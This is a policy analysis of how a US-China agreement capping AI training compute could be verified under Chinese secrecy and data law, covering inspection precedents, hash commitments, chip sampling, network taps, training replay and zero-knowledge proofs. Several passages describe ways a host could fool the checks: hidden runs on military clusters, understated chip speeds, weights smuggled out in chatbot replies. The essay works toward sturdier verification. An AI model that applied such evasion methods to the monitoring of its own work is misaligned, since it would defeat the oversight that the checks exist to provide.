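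The first account is still right that "potential" is an easy standard to meet. An agreement would have to specify what a lab must do to show that secrecy doesn't cover its commercial work, and a signed statement would not be enough.

### Would separate clusters help?

An agreement could require China and the United States to keep military AI work on separate clusters from civilian work. The operator of a purely civilian site would have no classified system to protect and much less reason to turn an inspector away. It could hand over the chip ledger and the training totals without working out which entries a military customer had classified. Chinese law already encourages this separation by keeping state secrets off ordinary computers. Separation would also avoid some arguments about shrouding parts of a mixed site, but companies would have to pay for duplicate equipment and couldn't move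 idle chips between military and civilian work.

Inspecting civilian sites would not show what happens in the military cluster. A cluster as large as the hypothetical data center could train a model past the 10²⁶ cap by itself, and a smaller one could finish a run that began elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model at a civilian site with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and passes its inspection. The army then copies the weights to a military cluster with 5,000 chips and adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes about four months. The model is now over the cap, although every record at the civilian site is accurate. An agreement could count the civilian run toward the military total, but inspectors would have no way to measure the operations added on the military cluster.

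Separating military from civilian chips might even make Beijing less willing to declare the civilian ones. If inspectors had a complete civilian inventory of 2.3 million chips, and American analysts estimated from production and imports that China had 2.6 million in total, the difference would suggest a military stock of about 300,000. Smuggled and broken chips would make the estimate rough, but Chinese officials might still object that a civilian list would reveal the size of the military stock. A cleaner separation would strengthen that objection.

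## Could Chinese law let a foreign inspector see protected material?

Chinese law lets foreigners see protected material, even state secrets, if the right officials approve first. An inspection could need up to four approvals. Separating military from civilian computing would make inspections easier, but a purely civilian operator can also hold protected material.

| Approval | When an operator needs it | Who decides | Time limit (working days) | Does viewing inside China count? |
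|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of state secrets to foreigners | For anything classified | Varies by field; for maps, the natural resources authorities | 20 for maps, plus a possible 10 | Yes |
| Data-export security assessment | For important data | The Cyberspace Administration | About 57 from filing | Possibly |
| Article 36 of the Data Security Law | For any data, if the recipient is a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body | "Competent authorities", which the law does not name | None published | Probably |
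| Technology export license | For restricted technology on the export catalog | The commerce ministry, with the science ministry | 30 | Probably not |

These approvals don't replace one another, and CISTEC warned in 2024 that China's export-control and data laws would increasingly apply to the same files.

### Permission to show a state secret

Before 2024, a state body that needed to give a secret to a foreigner had to get approval from a central or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The current law only requires state bodies to follow "relevant state provisions" (NPC Observer prints the old and new versions side by side). Under the State Council's implementing regulations, these bodies must also review the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure the recipient complies. Neither text names the official who approves the disclosure.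 Both address only state organs and units that handle state secrets, so a private developer with a classified file would presumably have to ask whoever classified it.

Mapping again has the clearest public rules. The natural resources ministry's measures on giving classified survey data to foreigners, posted on gov.cn, work roughly like this:

1. The Chinese partner in a government-approved project applies. It names the foreign recipient, explains why the recipient needs the data, and submits a draft confidentiality agreement.
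2. The ministry, or its provincial counterpart for local projects, consults the military. It then has 20 working days to decide, or 30 with an extension, not counting the time the military takes.
3. Officials can require a designated institution to process the data first so that they reveal less.
4. The Chinese partner must recover the data within six months of the project's end, and destroy them or return them to the approving authority.

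Officials must refuse to share classified data if unclassified data would meet the need. If they applied the same test to AI, an inspector who asked for a classified training log would probably get only a total, provided the total was unclassified and enough to check the cap. The measures also assume that the Chinese side can take the data back, which it could do with a paper map but not with what an inspector remembers.

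The inspector would have to read any classified file in a place that meets secrecy standards, and would need separate approval to take it out of China. Top-secret files can't leave the country unless another state rule allows it.

Declassifying a file would avoid these restrictions. The body that classified it, or that body's superior, can declassify it early. If a ministry kept something secret while working on a decision and then chooses to publish it, the secrecy ends on publication. But publication would give the file to everyone, including intelligence services that are not party to the agreement.

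### Permission to export important data

Under the Cyberspace Administration's 2022 measures on data-export assessments, a company first assesses the risks itself, considering how sensitive the data are, why the recipient wants them and whether the recipient can protect them. It then applies through the agency's provincial office, which has five working days to check that the application is complete. The national office has seven more to accept it and normally another 45 to decide. The total is 57 working days, though officials can extend the last stage for complicated cases.

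Officials also consider the data laws and security conditions of the recipient's country, and the contract must restrict onward transfers. These tests suit commercial transfers, such as a car company sending design files to Germany. But an inspectorate's job is to report to its member governments, which would include the United States, and a strict limit on onward transfers would prevent that.

Companies often pass the assessment, though. The Cyberspace Administration reported that by March 2025 it had decided 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. It had cleared 325 of the 509 data items in those applications. But companies probably applied mostly for data they expected the regulator to clear, and there is no sign that any application concerned a frontier model.

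### Would Article 36 cover a treaty inspectorate?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law could stop an inspection even if the inspector sought no state secrets or important data. In the English text on Cyber Policy Portal, the article bars anyone in China from giving data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The authorities handle requests from such bodies under the relevant laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law A New Milestone in Data Legislation* (2021).

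Lawyers disagree about how much a treaty would change. Han Kun reads the article as requiring approval only where no treaty, agreement or reciprocal arrangement applies. That seems inconsistent with the text, which mentions treaties only in the part about how officials handle requests. The ban on companies sharing data without approval has no exception for treaties. Global Law Office (2021) noted that legislators changed the provision substantially during drafting, and the 2020 draft had said that treaty terms would govern where a treaty covered foreign requests for data. It is therefore safer to assume that companies need approval even where a treaty applies. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, also treats the article as a blocking statute, meaning a law that stops companies from complying directly with foreign authorities.

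The article probably wouldn't cover an international inspectorate like the chemical-weapons or nuclear agencies, because such a body belongs to no foreign state and checks declarations rather than prosecuting anyone. A purely bilateral agreement would be riskier. If the United States drew its inspectors from the Commerce Department, whose export-control bureau employs enforcement agents, the operator would be dealing with something very close to a foreign law-enforcement body. An international inspectorate could cause the same problem if it passed serial numbers to that bureau.

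*China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (Jones Day, 2021) notes that the law does not define the restriction's scope or how to get approval. A cautious cloud company would therefore ask for approval no matter who the inspector worked for. An agreement could resolve this uncertainty by naming the Chinese authority responsible for approval and having it approve access to the agreed records in advance.

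### Is looking at a screen an export?

For state secrets, it makes no difference whether the inspector takes a file or only reads a screen in the hypothetical data center. The secrecy bureau's rules on investigating leaks, in force since 2018, count a secret as leaked when someone who should not know it learns it. They also count it as leaked when it has gone beyond the people allowed access to it and nobody can prove that an outsider did not learn it. An operator who left an inspector alone with an unlocked terminal might therefore have to prove that the inspector hadn't looked.

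Data law is less clear. When the Cyberspace Administration issued its measures, an official explained that "export" includes letting overseas organizations or individuals access data that stay in China. The official was probably thinking of remote access, but taken literally, the definition also covers an inspector based in The Hague who reads the data while visiting Guizhou. A 2017 draft standard went further and counted as export giving data to bodies inside China that Chinese courts had no jurisdiction over. That wording would have fitted international inspectors well, because they usually have legal immunity.

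Article 36 forbids companies to "provide" data. The Data Security Law lists providing and transmitting as separate activities, which suggests that a company can provide data without sending a file anywhere.

Technology export controls leave the most room for an inspector to view model weights, because they cover transfers out of China and a model has too many weights to memorize. However, an inspector could memorize a training setting, such as a learning rate, and take it home. Beijing could also block viewing by moving the technology from the export catalog to the control list under its 2020 Export Control Law, which covers supplying controlled items to foreign organizations and individuals as well as sending them abroad.

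### How companies clear documents for foreign stock markets

Chinese companies that list their shares abroad already have to decide what foreigners may see, under rules that took effect on March 31, 2023. China's securities regulator wrote the rules with the finance ministry, the secrecy bureau and the archives administration, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). The rules also apply to Hong Kong listings, so they cover Z.ai and MiniMax, two AI developers that went public there in January 2026.

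If a listed developer's foreign bankers ask to read its contract with a ministry, the developer must first check whether the contract contains state secrets or the work secrets of a state organ. If it does, the developer needs approval from the department with authority over the material, and must then notify the secrecy bureau at the same level of government. The developer and the bankers also sign a confidentiality agreement. Working papers that the bankers or auditors produce in China must stay there unless officials approve their export.

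If the developer can't tell whether the contract contains a state secret, it must ask the secrecy authorities. For a possible work secret, it asks the ministry responsible for the subject. Private companies rarely have a published way to get such a ruling, and this one covers only documents connected with the listing.

Under the new rules, a foreign securities regulator that wants to inspect a company must go through a cooperation arrangement with its Chinese counterpart, and the company needs Chinese officials' consent before it hands anything over. The 2009 rules had also required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections or foreign regulators to rely on the Chinese results, but the new rules dropped that requirement.

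An AI agreement could copy most of this procedure, including its coverage of work secrets. Few other rules for releasing work secrets are public. Important data would still need separate treatment. The companion listing measures, printed in a filing on HKEXnews (2025), only require companies to follow the ordinary rules when they send such data abroad.

### China's experience with chemical inspections

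China has received more foreign chemical inspectors than any other country. They come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had made 701 inspections in China, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to a government white paper carried by China Daily. Most of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China at the end of the Second World War. In November 2025 the Chinese Delegation (2025) told the treaty's members that China had received 33 industrial inspections a year for three years, and that none had found an issue needing further attention.

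The system starts with companies declaring the chemicals they make or use to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. In 2023 China declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). At 33 inspections a year, the OPCW would need 42 years to inspect all 1,390 once. The system therefore depends on complete declarations and on companies not knowing which of them will be inspected next.

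Some inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are not very intrusive. China's 2015 report on implementing the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, lists seven visits that year to facilities for one class of restricted chemicals and records on-site sampling and analysis at only one.

Foreign inspectors can enter some military sites. The convention lets each member keep one small facility for making the most dangerous chemicals for protective research, if it admits inspectors. China's facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences, and the OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019.

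China also built a domestic system to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) dates the main regulation to 1995, about a year before legislators approved ratification. Seventeen government agencies now coordinate the work, including the reception of inspectors, and an office in the industry ministry runs it day to day. A chemical company that receives an inspector therefore doesn't have to work out which agency might object.

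The convention protects whatever else is on the site through managed access, which lets the host shroud or withhold sensitive items while still proving compliance. In a challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another at short notice, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a restricted substance is present. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way, and it can't use these protections to hide a violation. The convention also limits what information inspectors may ask for and requires them to sign secrecy agreements. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so China's hundreds of routine visits don't show how it would behave in one.

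### Nuclear safeguards

China has been more selective about nuclear sites. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which facilities to offer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it has not offered its weapons facilities. The agency then decides which of the offered facilities to inspect. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China has offered 30 facilities, including power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. The agency has inspected only a few of them.

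China signed its nuclear safeguards agreement in 1988, and its additional protocol came into force in 2002. In countries without nuclear weapons, such protocols give inspectors wider access and include rules on managed access. China's version mostly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those countries. China's Atomic Energy Law, in force since January 2026, also requires compliance with nuclear treaties.

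The nuclear test-ban treaty is a less familiar precedent. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not in force, but it has built ten of its 11 planned monitoring stations. The treaty organization certified one in Kunming in August 2025. China has therefore accepted international monitoring equipment on its soil without being bound by the treaty. However, these stations detect explosions at a distance and reveal almost nothing about the buildings around them.

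### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical inspections show that Chinese secrecy law is compatible with routine foreign visits to private companies. Most of the 508 industrial inspections were at plants making ordinary commercial products, so they don't show that the law is compatible with visits to whatever Beijing considers most sensitive. The nuclear record suggests that China prefers to choose what foreigners see when its own weapons are involved.

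Copying is a bigger problem with model weights than with a chemical plant. An inspector who learned a plant's layout would still need years and a lot of money to build another. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a playing card. If someone left with that drive, a confidentiality agreement could not undo the copying. Managed access would therefore have to control every cable and port as well as what the inspector saw.

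Chemical inspectors can also limit a test to whether a banned substance is present, and physical traces may remain after production stops. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a training run it finished last year, so an AI inspector would depend more on company records, which are easier to falsify than physical traces and contain more trade secrets.

OPCW inspectors work for all 193 member states, whereas a US-China agreement would give the information to China's main competitor in the technology being inspected. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also argued, in the nuclear context, that verification should follow from a specific treaty rather than a universal template. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably object to copying the chemical weapons rules wholesale.

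### What a treaty would need

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any agreement with terms that conflict with Chinese statutes. An agreement requiring companies to show protected files to foreigners would probably conflict with them, so a joint statement by two presidents would not be enough to give inspectors access.

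Even if China ratified an inspection treaty, it would be unclear whether the treaty overrode the secrecy law. China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties override statutes. Some Chinese laws expressly give treaties priority, but the secrecy law does not. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law commits China to keep its treaties in good faith, but it also bars applying them in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official could cite that restriction to object to a particular inspection.

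The State Council would therefore need to issue an implementing regulation, as it did for chemicals. It could probably clear all four approvals without amending a statute:

- The secrecy law leaves disclosure to foreigners to "relevant state provisions", which the regulation could supply.
- The data-export measures give way where laws or State Council regulations provide otherwise.
- Article 36 leaves approval to "competent authorities", and the regulation could name one.
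- The ordinary technology-export rules are themselves a State Council regulation.

The Central Military Commission would need to issue separate rules for the armed forces. The regulation should also state that a company acts lawfully when it shows inspectors the agreed items, since the espionage law punishes people for providing sensitive material illegally.

For classified items, a special release procedure would work better than declassification. A national list of AI clusters could stay secret from the public while named inspectors read it in an approved room, much as foreign partners can use classified maps. Chinese secrecy law could also protect what China learned from inspecting American data centers, because its definition of state secrets includes matters that China has promised another party to keep confidential. American negotiators would presumably want that promise before they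 opened the data centers to inspection.

Officials would have to give these approvals in advance and for whole categories of records. If an operator applied for them one after another and each took its normal maximum, the wait would be 107 working days (20, 57 and 30), or about five months. This estimate uses the time limit in the map rules for the secrecy approval. In five months, an operator could finish the hypothetical hundred-day run and clear the cluster. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives many industrial plants 120 hours' notice of an inspection.

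### Could China's leaders simply waive the rules?

The law may constrain Beijing less than this suggests. Article 3 of the secrecy law puts secrecy work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a central Party body sets its policy. The state secrets regime protects the state's interests, so the state's leaders can decide that an agreement justifies a disclosure. On this view, a Chinese negotiator who says that the law forbids inspection is stating an opening position. In August 2022, when Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges, Beijing agreed to let US inspectors examine audit papers in China and Hong Kong that it had long withheld partly on secrecy grounds. Chinese officials had already published a draft of the new listing rules that April, according to Han Kun.

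The argument is persuasive about whether China could agree to inspections. No Chinese statute would stop a determined leadership for long, so American negotiators shouldn't treat a reference to the secrecy law as a final refusal. The argument is weaker on whether the inspections would work. Party leaders would approve the agreement, but an engineer in Guizhou would decide whether to open a particular log. That engineer could face a leak investigation years later, possibly under different leaders, and would want a written rule to rely on. A waiver that exists only as a political understanding is also easy to withdraw, because officials could end the inspections without an announcement by applying the ordinary law again.

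## Which verification methods avoid handing over protected material?

Beijing would find it easier to approve inspections in advance if inspectors took away very little. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs without taking copies of the models. In this scheme, as described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software on each AI chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights and computes a short fingerprint of it. Inspectors later compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with the developer's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the wider range of methods that governments could use.

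*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main options into six layers by source of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the chips' traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. What leaves the host's control matters more for Chinese law, and this can be nothing, a few totals, a proof or a yes-or-no answer, or a complete copy.

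### Watching from outside

A foreign government can photograph a data center from orbit without asking the operator for anything. Analysts recognize data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the hypothetical data center with 20,000 chips would draw 40 megawatts and be hard to miss. A military cluster with 5,000 chips would draw 10 megawatts, right at the detection limit, and the army could hide it in a building that already had large cooling units.

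Heat images also allow a rough estimate of power use. The site would consume 96 gigawatt-hours if it ran at 40 megawatts for a hundred days. If the operator declared that it had switched off half its chips, a steady heat signal would contradict the declaration. But chips that answer chatbot questions get hot too, so an analyst couldn't tell from the heat whether a forbidden training run had taken place.

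Analysts can also count chips through sales records. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. But it located sites housing only 15% of the chips, though it was looking for large sites and used only public sources.

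This accounting works best for imported chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, and three non-Chinese companies make the fast memory they use, so foreign governments can get good records. Huawei's chips increasingly come from factories in China, whose records are also in China. As Chinese data centers switch to domestic chips, foreign governments can learn less from sales figures.

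Chinese officials might call outside observation espionage, but that objection is weak for satellites because China also photographs other countries from orbit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to verify their arms agreements, and an AI agreement could include the same promise. People on the ground would have much less protection. An analyst who flew a drone with a thermal camera past a data center in Guizhou, or paid a grid employee for the data center's meter readings, could be charged under the Counter-Espionage Law even if nobody had classified the information. Buying chip-sales records inside China could also violate the supply-chain regulation if another rule protected those records.

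### Declaring totals

In the hypothetical inspection, the developer declares 7 × 10²⁵ operations and the cloud company declares 20,000 chips. For a commercial site, these numbers are probably trade secrets at most, and the companies could disclose them immediately. But the inspector needs a reason to believe them. If the companies also disclose the type of chip and how many hours they ran so that the inspector can check the computation, they reveal how fast the chips run.

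Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, expects totals to be too coarse to prevent covert AI development. The paper also considers rules broader than a cap, including bans on certain uses of AI, and a total would reveal almost nothing about those. A true total is enough for a cap, so the inspector needs a way to test the total without reading the log behind it.

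### Committing to a file without showing it

Most of these tests start with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same string. A developer can therefore give an inspector the string and keep the file secret, but can't replace the file later without the inspector noticing.

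The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A commitment made with SHA-256, a common hash function, takes up 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. It is about 60 billion times smaller than the weights, so an inspector could not rebuild them from it.

An inspector could guess the contents of a short or predictable file from its hash. If a company committed to its chip count by hashing only the number, the inspector could hash every number up to ten million in a few seconds and see which one matched. Nvidia knows the serial numbers of the chips it has sold, and if Washington obtained that list, it could hash each one and look for matches among a Chinese operator's commitments. The standard remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal that number only when opening the entry.

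A developer can also commit to a fictional log. The commitment becomes useful when an inspector has randomly chosen lines checked, because the developer had to commit to every line before knowing which ones the inspector would choose.

No published Chinese rule appears to address whether the hash of a protected file is itself protected. A hash probably isn't important data, since it is hard to see how leaking 256 meaningless bits could directly endanger national security. The export catalog probably wouldn't cover a hash of weights either.

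Hashes are harder to use for classified files. The Chinese term for a hash digest, 摘要, is also the ordinary word for a summary, although a hash doesn't summarize a secret in any useful sense. China's Cryptography Law reserves certain cryptography for protecting state secrets and treats that cryptography as a state secret too. It assigns commercial cryptography, which foreigners can inspect, to information that isn't a state secret. An official could therefore reasonably hesitate to let a state laboratory publish an ordinary hash of a classified model, which would also confirm that the model existed on a certain date.

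### Checking 299 chips

The cloud company can commit to its chip list with a separate commitment for each entry. An inspector then chooses entries at random, the company opens them, and the inspector walks to the racks to see whether those chips are there. If 1% of the entries are false, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true one. The chance of finding at least one false entry in 299 checks is

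1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the list, so 299 would be enough for 20,000 chips or for 2 million. In the hypothetical data center, 1% is 200 chips. To have the same chance of finding a false entry if only 0.1% of a long list were false, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks.

Checking entries reveals listed chips that are missing from the building. To find unlisted chips, the inspector would have to choose rack positions at random and ask the company to open the matching entries. Neither check would find an undeclared second building.

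The sample of 299 serial numbers, 1.5% of the list, would reveal the share of domestic chips at the site almost as well as the whole list would. If a quarter of the sampled chips were foreign, the inspector could infer that about a quarter of all the chips at the site were foreign, give or take five percentage points. Beijing's reference rules suggest that officials consider such shares sensitive.

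A sealed reader could prevent this by comparing each chip with its entry and showing only a green or red light. Nuclear engineers have built devices on this principle. Cankaya describes one called CIVET, which analyzes radiation from a warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go answer. The chip reader would also keep serial numbers from the US Commerce Department. But both governments would have to trust the reader, and they have already argued about whether to trust each other's electronics.

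### Signed reports from chips and the H20 dispute

A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a report of the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody changed it. Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most transparent way to see what AI chips do. The weights and the log could stay where they are while an inspector received only a signed statement that the chips had run the declared program.

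A chip's signed report is only as reliable as the chip. Most chips in Chinese data centers come from Nvidia or from Chinese makers such as Huawei. The US government would have little reason to believe a report signed by a Huawei chip, and the Chinese government has publicly questioned what Nvidia's chips might do.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules (Fortune, 2025). The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Its statement, translated in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), cited three laws, including the Data Security Law, and referred to American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied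 that its chips had backdoors. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work.

The Chinese government does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor, and it had a commercial motive to complain because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry about tracking has since become more realistic, because the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track where advanced chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the methods could include inspections, statements by companies, or location signals from the chips themselves. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's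 representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. The bill is one of three chip measures that Congress may add to its annual defense bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers thought such legislation had become more likely.

If Chinese officials let American chips report on themselves as part of an inspection, they would be accepting roughly the function that the regulator complained about in 2025. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also forge its reports. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. Signed reports would be far more useful if each side could check the other's chip designs and factories, but Chinese and American chipmakers would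 both have a lot to lose from that.

### Intercepting a data center's traffic

Another approach is to monitor the traffic entering and leaving a data center rather than the AI chips inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that hashes all of this traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the host stores the traffic itself. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the host has to load the matching traffic into a sealed checking facility, which tests whether the declared work explains it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

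The design uses simple optics because the two sides distrust each other. The hashes travel to the inspectors through a glass splitter that gives the host an identical copy. The host can recompute every hash and confirm that the inspectors' device sent nothing else. The splitter is two fused strands of glass with no software, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. Another component delays and resends the signals so that nobody can hide a message in their timing.

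The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the content, so the bigger risk of a leak comes from a dishonest host, which could hide the results of secret work in the answers its chatbot sends to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could smuggle out 40 megabits per second this way from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The host could also have someone carry the model out on a drive. Intercepting traffic makes the results of a secret run harder to use but doesn't stop the run, and inspectors would still need guards at the doors.

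No one had demonstrated the complete device in hardware when the paper came out in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines traffic interception with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with clusters that only run finished models. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with one another, and engineers don't yet know whether splitters can work on those links.

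### Data about the building

Monitoring also exposes information about the site. Engineers need the network layout to install a device on every outside cable. Cankaya's full system would also need cameras that record who touches which machine, and sensors that detect radio signals in case the host is sending data out wirelessly. If officials have designated the data center as critical information infrastructure, much of this information could be important data, even if it reveals little about the model.

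The radio sensors could cause a separate problem because the Counter-Espionage Law bans the illegal possession of specialized spying equipment. A foreign team that brought radio receivers into a Chinese data center would want a written exemption first. Cankaya answers that the sensors would send inspectors only an alarm. That would limit what leaves the building, but an official would also want to know what the sensors could record and who could read their memory. The simplest solution would be for a Chinese body to own the sensors and keep the recordings, while inspectors help choose and test the equipment.

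### Repeating part of a training run

A test of the training records is based on Shavit's idea. The developer commits to the weights after each update, along with the data and settings that produced the update. The inspector picks an update at random. A separate machine repeats it from the previous weights and compares the result with the commitment.

The hypothetical model with one trillion parameters was trained on 12 trillion tokens. If the developer updated the weights after every 94.4 million tokens, the largest batch that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run had about 127,000 updates, roughly one every 68 seconds. Commitments to all of them would fit in 4 megabytes. A checking machine with 200 of the same chips, a hundredth of the cluster, would need almost two hours to repeat one update and about 24 days to repeat 299. The developer couldn't store the weights from every update, which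 would take up at least 127,000 terabytes, so it would have to recreate the ones it needed from the nearest saved checkpoint.

The checking machine must get the same result as the original, but chips can produce slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing commercial AI services, allows small differences in the results and uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records. Requiring an exact match would leave less room for cheating. Cankaya argues in a working paper that exact replay is possible if the host records its hardware, software versions and batch sizes. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software for V4 that makes results exactly repeatable.

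A matching result proves that the developer did the work it declared, but it doesn't rule out extra work that would break the cap. A developer could hide such work by claiming that its software ran at 40% of the chips' top speed when it really ran at 60%. The declared run would then have taken about two-thirds of the hundred days, leaving time for a secret run of roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to take the total past the cap. Baker and colleagues list estimating a program's best possible speed as an unsolved research problem. The checking machine could help by timing the declared software on the same kind of chip. It should then report only whether the declared speed was believable, since the speed itself would interest American analysts.

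Shavit suggested doing these checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks rival governments would never trust the same chips and proposes three small clusters instead, all inside the host's data center and cut off from every network. The host trusts one, the inspectors another, and a third party the last. All three receive the same files, and an answer gets out only if they agree on it. A malicious machine could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing. It would need 256 such disagreements to leak a 256-bit encryption key, so the two governments would agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

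Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Repeating training in a sealed room nearly achieves this technically, and it fits China's export controls well because no weights leave the country, but it fits other Chinese rules less well. A data regulator could argue that loading important data onto a machine that foreigners built and trust gives them access to the data, even if the machine is in Guizhou. A machine designed by the US government would also be unlikely to pass the inspection that Chinese secrecy law requires for classified systems.

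An implementing regulation could solve the problem for commercial files by treating the sealed room as a Chinese facility under Chinese custody. The inspectors' machine could then never leave China, because its memory might still contain the weights. For classified models, Beijing would have to write an exception to some of its strictest computer-security rules, and it might prefer to exclude those models from the agreement.

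To reproduce the results of Huawei's chips exactly on another machine, the inspectors' engineers would have to know how the chips round and add numbers, which Huawei may not want to disclose. The inspectors could avoid this by putting Huawei chips in their own cluster and checking the results with a simpler device they trusted. The Huawei chips would do the arithmetic without access to the answer the developer had committed to, so they couldn't just return it.

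### Proving a statement without revealing the file

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed room. They let a developer prove that a statement about a secret file is true without revealing anything else about the file. The inspector needs only a cryptographic commitment to the file, the statement and the proof, and can check the proof anywhere.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a secret model. The researchers are from Peking University, a quantum-technology company in the China Telecom group and two universities in Singapore. In their method, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score. For a model with 13 billion parameters and passages of 512 tokens,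 proving the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

Frontier models are far larger. Cankaya estimates that proving a single pass through a model a hundred times bigger would take one chip more than two hours, though this estimate extends an older method's results well beyond the sizes researchers have tested. The developer must also disclose the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. For an unreleased model, the architecture is a trade secret and possibly restricted technology. Other researchers have found a way to hide it, but so far only for a type of network used mainly for images.

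Neither method would prove how much computation went into training. Liang and colleagues chose to test the finished model because proving each step of training takes too long. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single update of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 127,000 updates in the hypothetical run would take more than three and a half years, and the model in that run is thousands of times larger than the network.

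Much simpler proofs could help enforce a cap now. A developer could commit to the total computation used in each training run and prove that it was below 10²⁶ operations without revealing the figure, using fast cryptographic methods that have existed for years. Fifty cloud companies could also commit to their chip counts in a form that lets inspectors learn only the sum. The inspectorate would never hold the individual numbers, which would largely answer the objection that harmless declarations become sensitive when a foreign body combines them. The proofs would show only that the committed numbers satisfied the rule, so inspectors would still have to sample chips and training updates to check whether the numbers were true.

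### Testing a model on the host's premises

Under an agreement that limited what models can do, the host would load the committed weights onto an isolated machine for testing. The inspectors would supply the questions, and only a score or a pass mark would leave the room. The inspectors would first have to confirm that the developer had not substituted a weaker model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on AI verification, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

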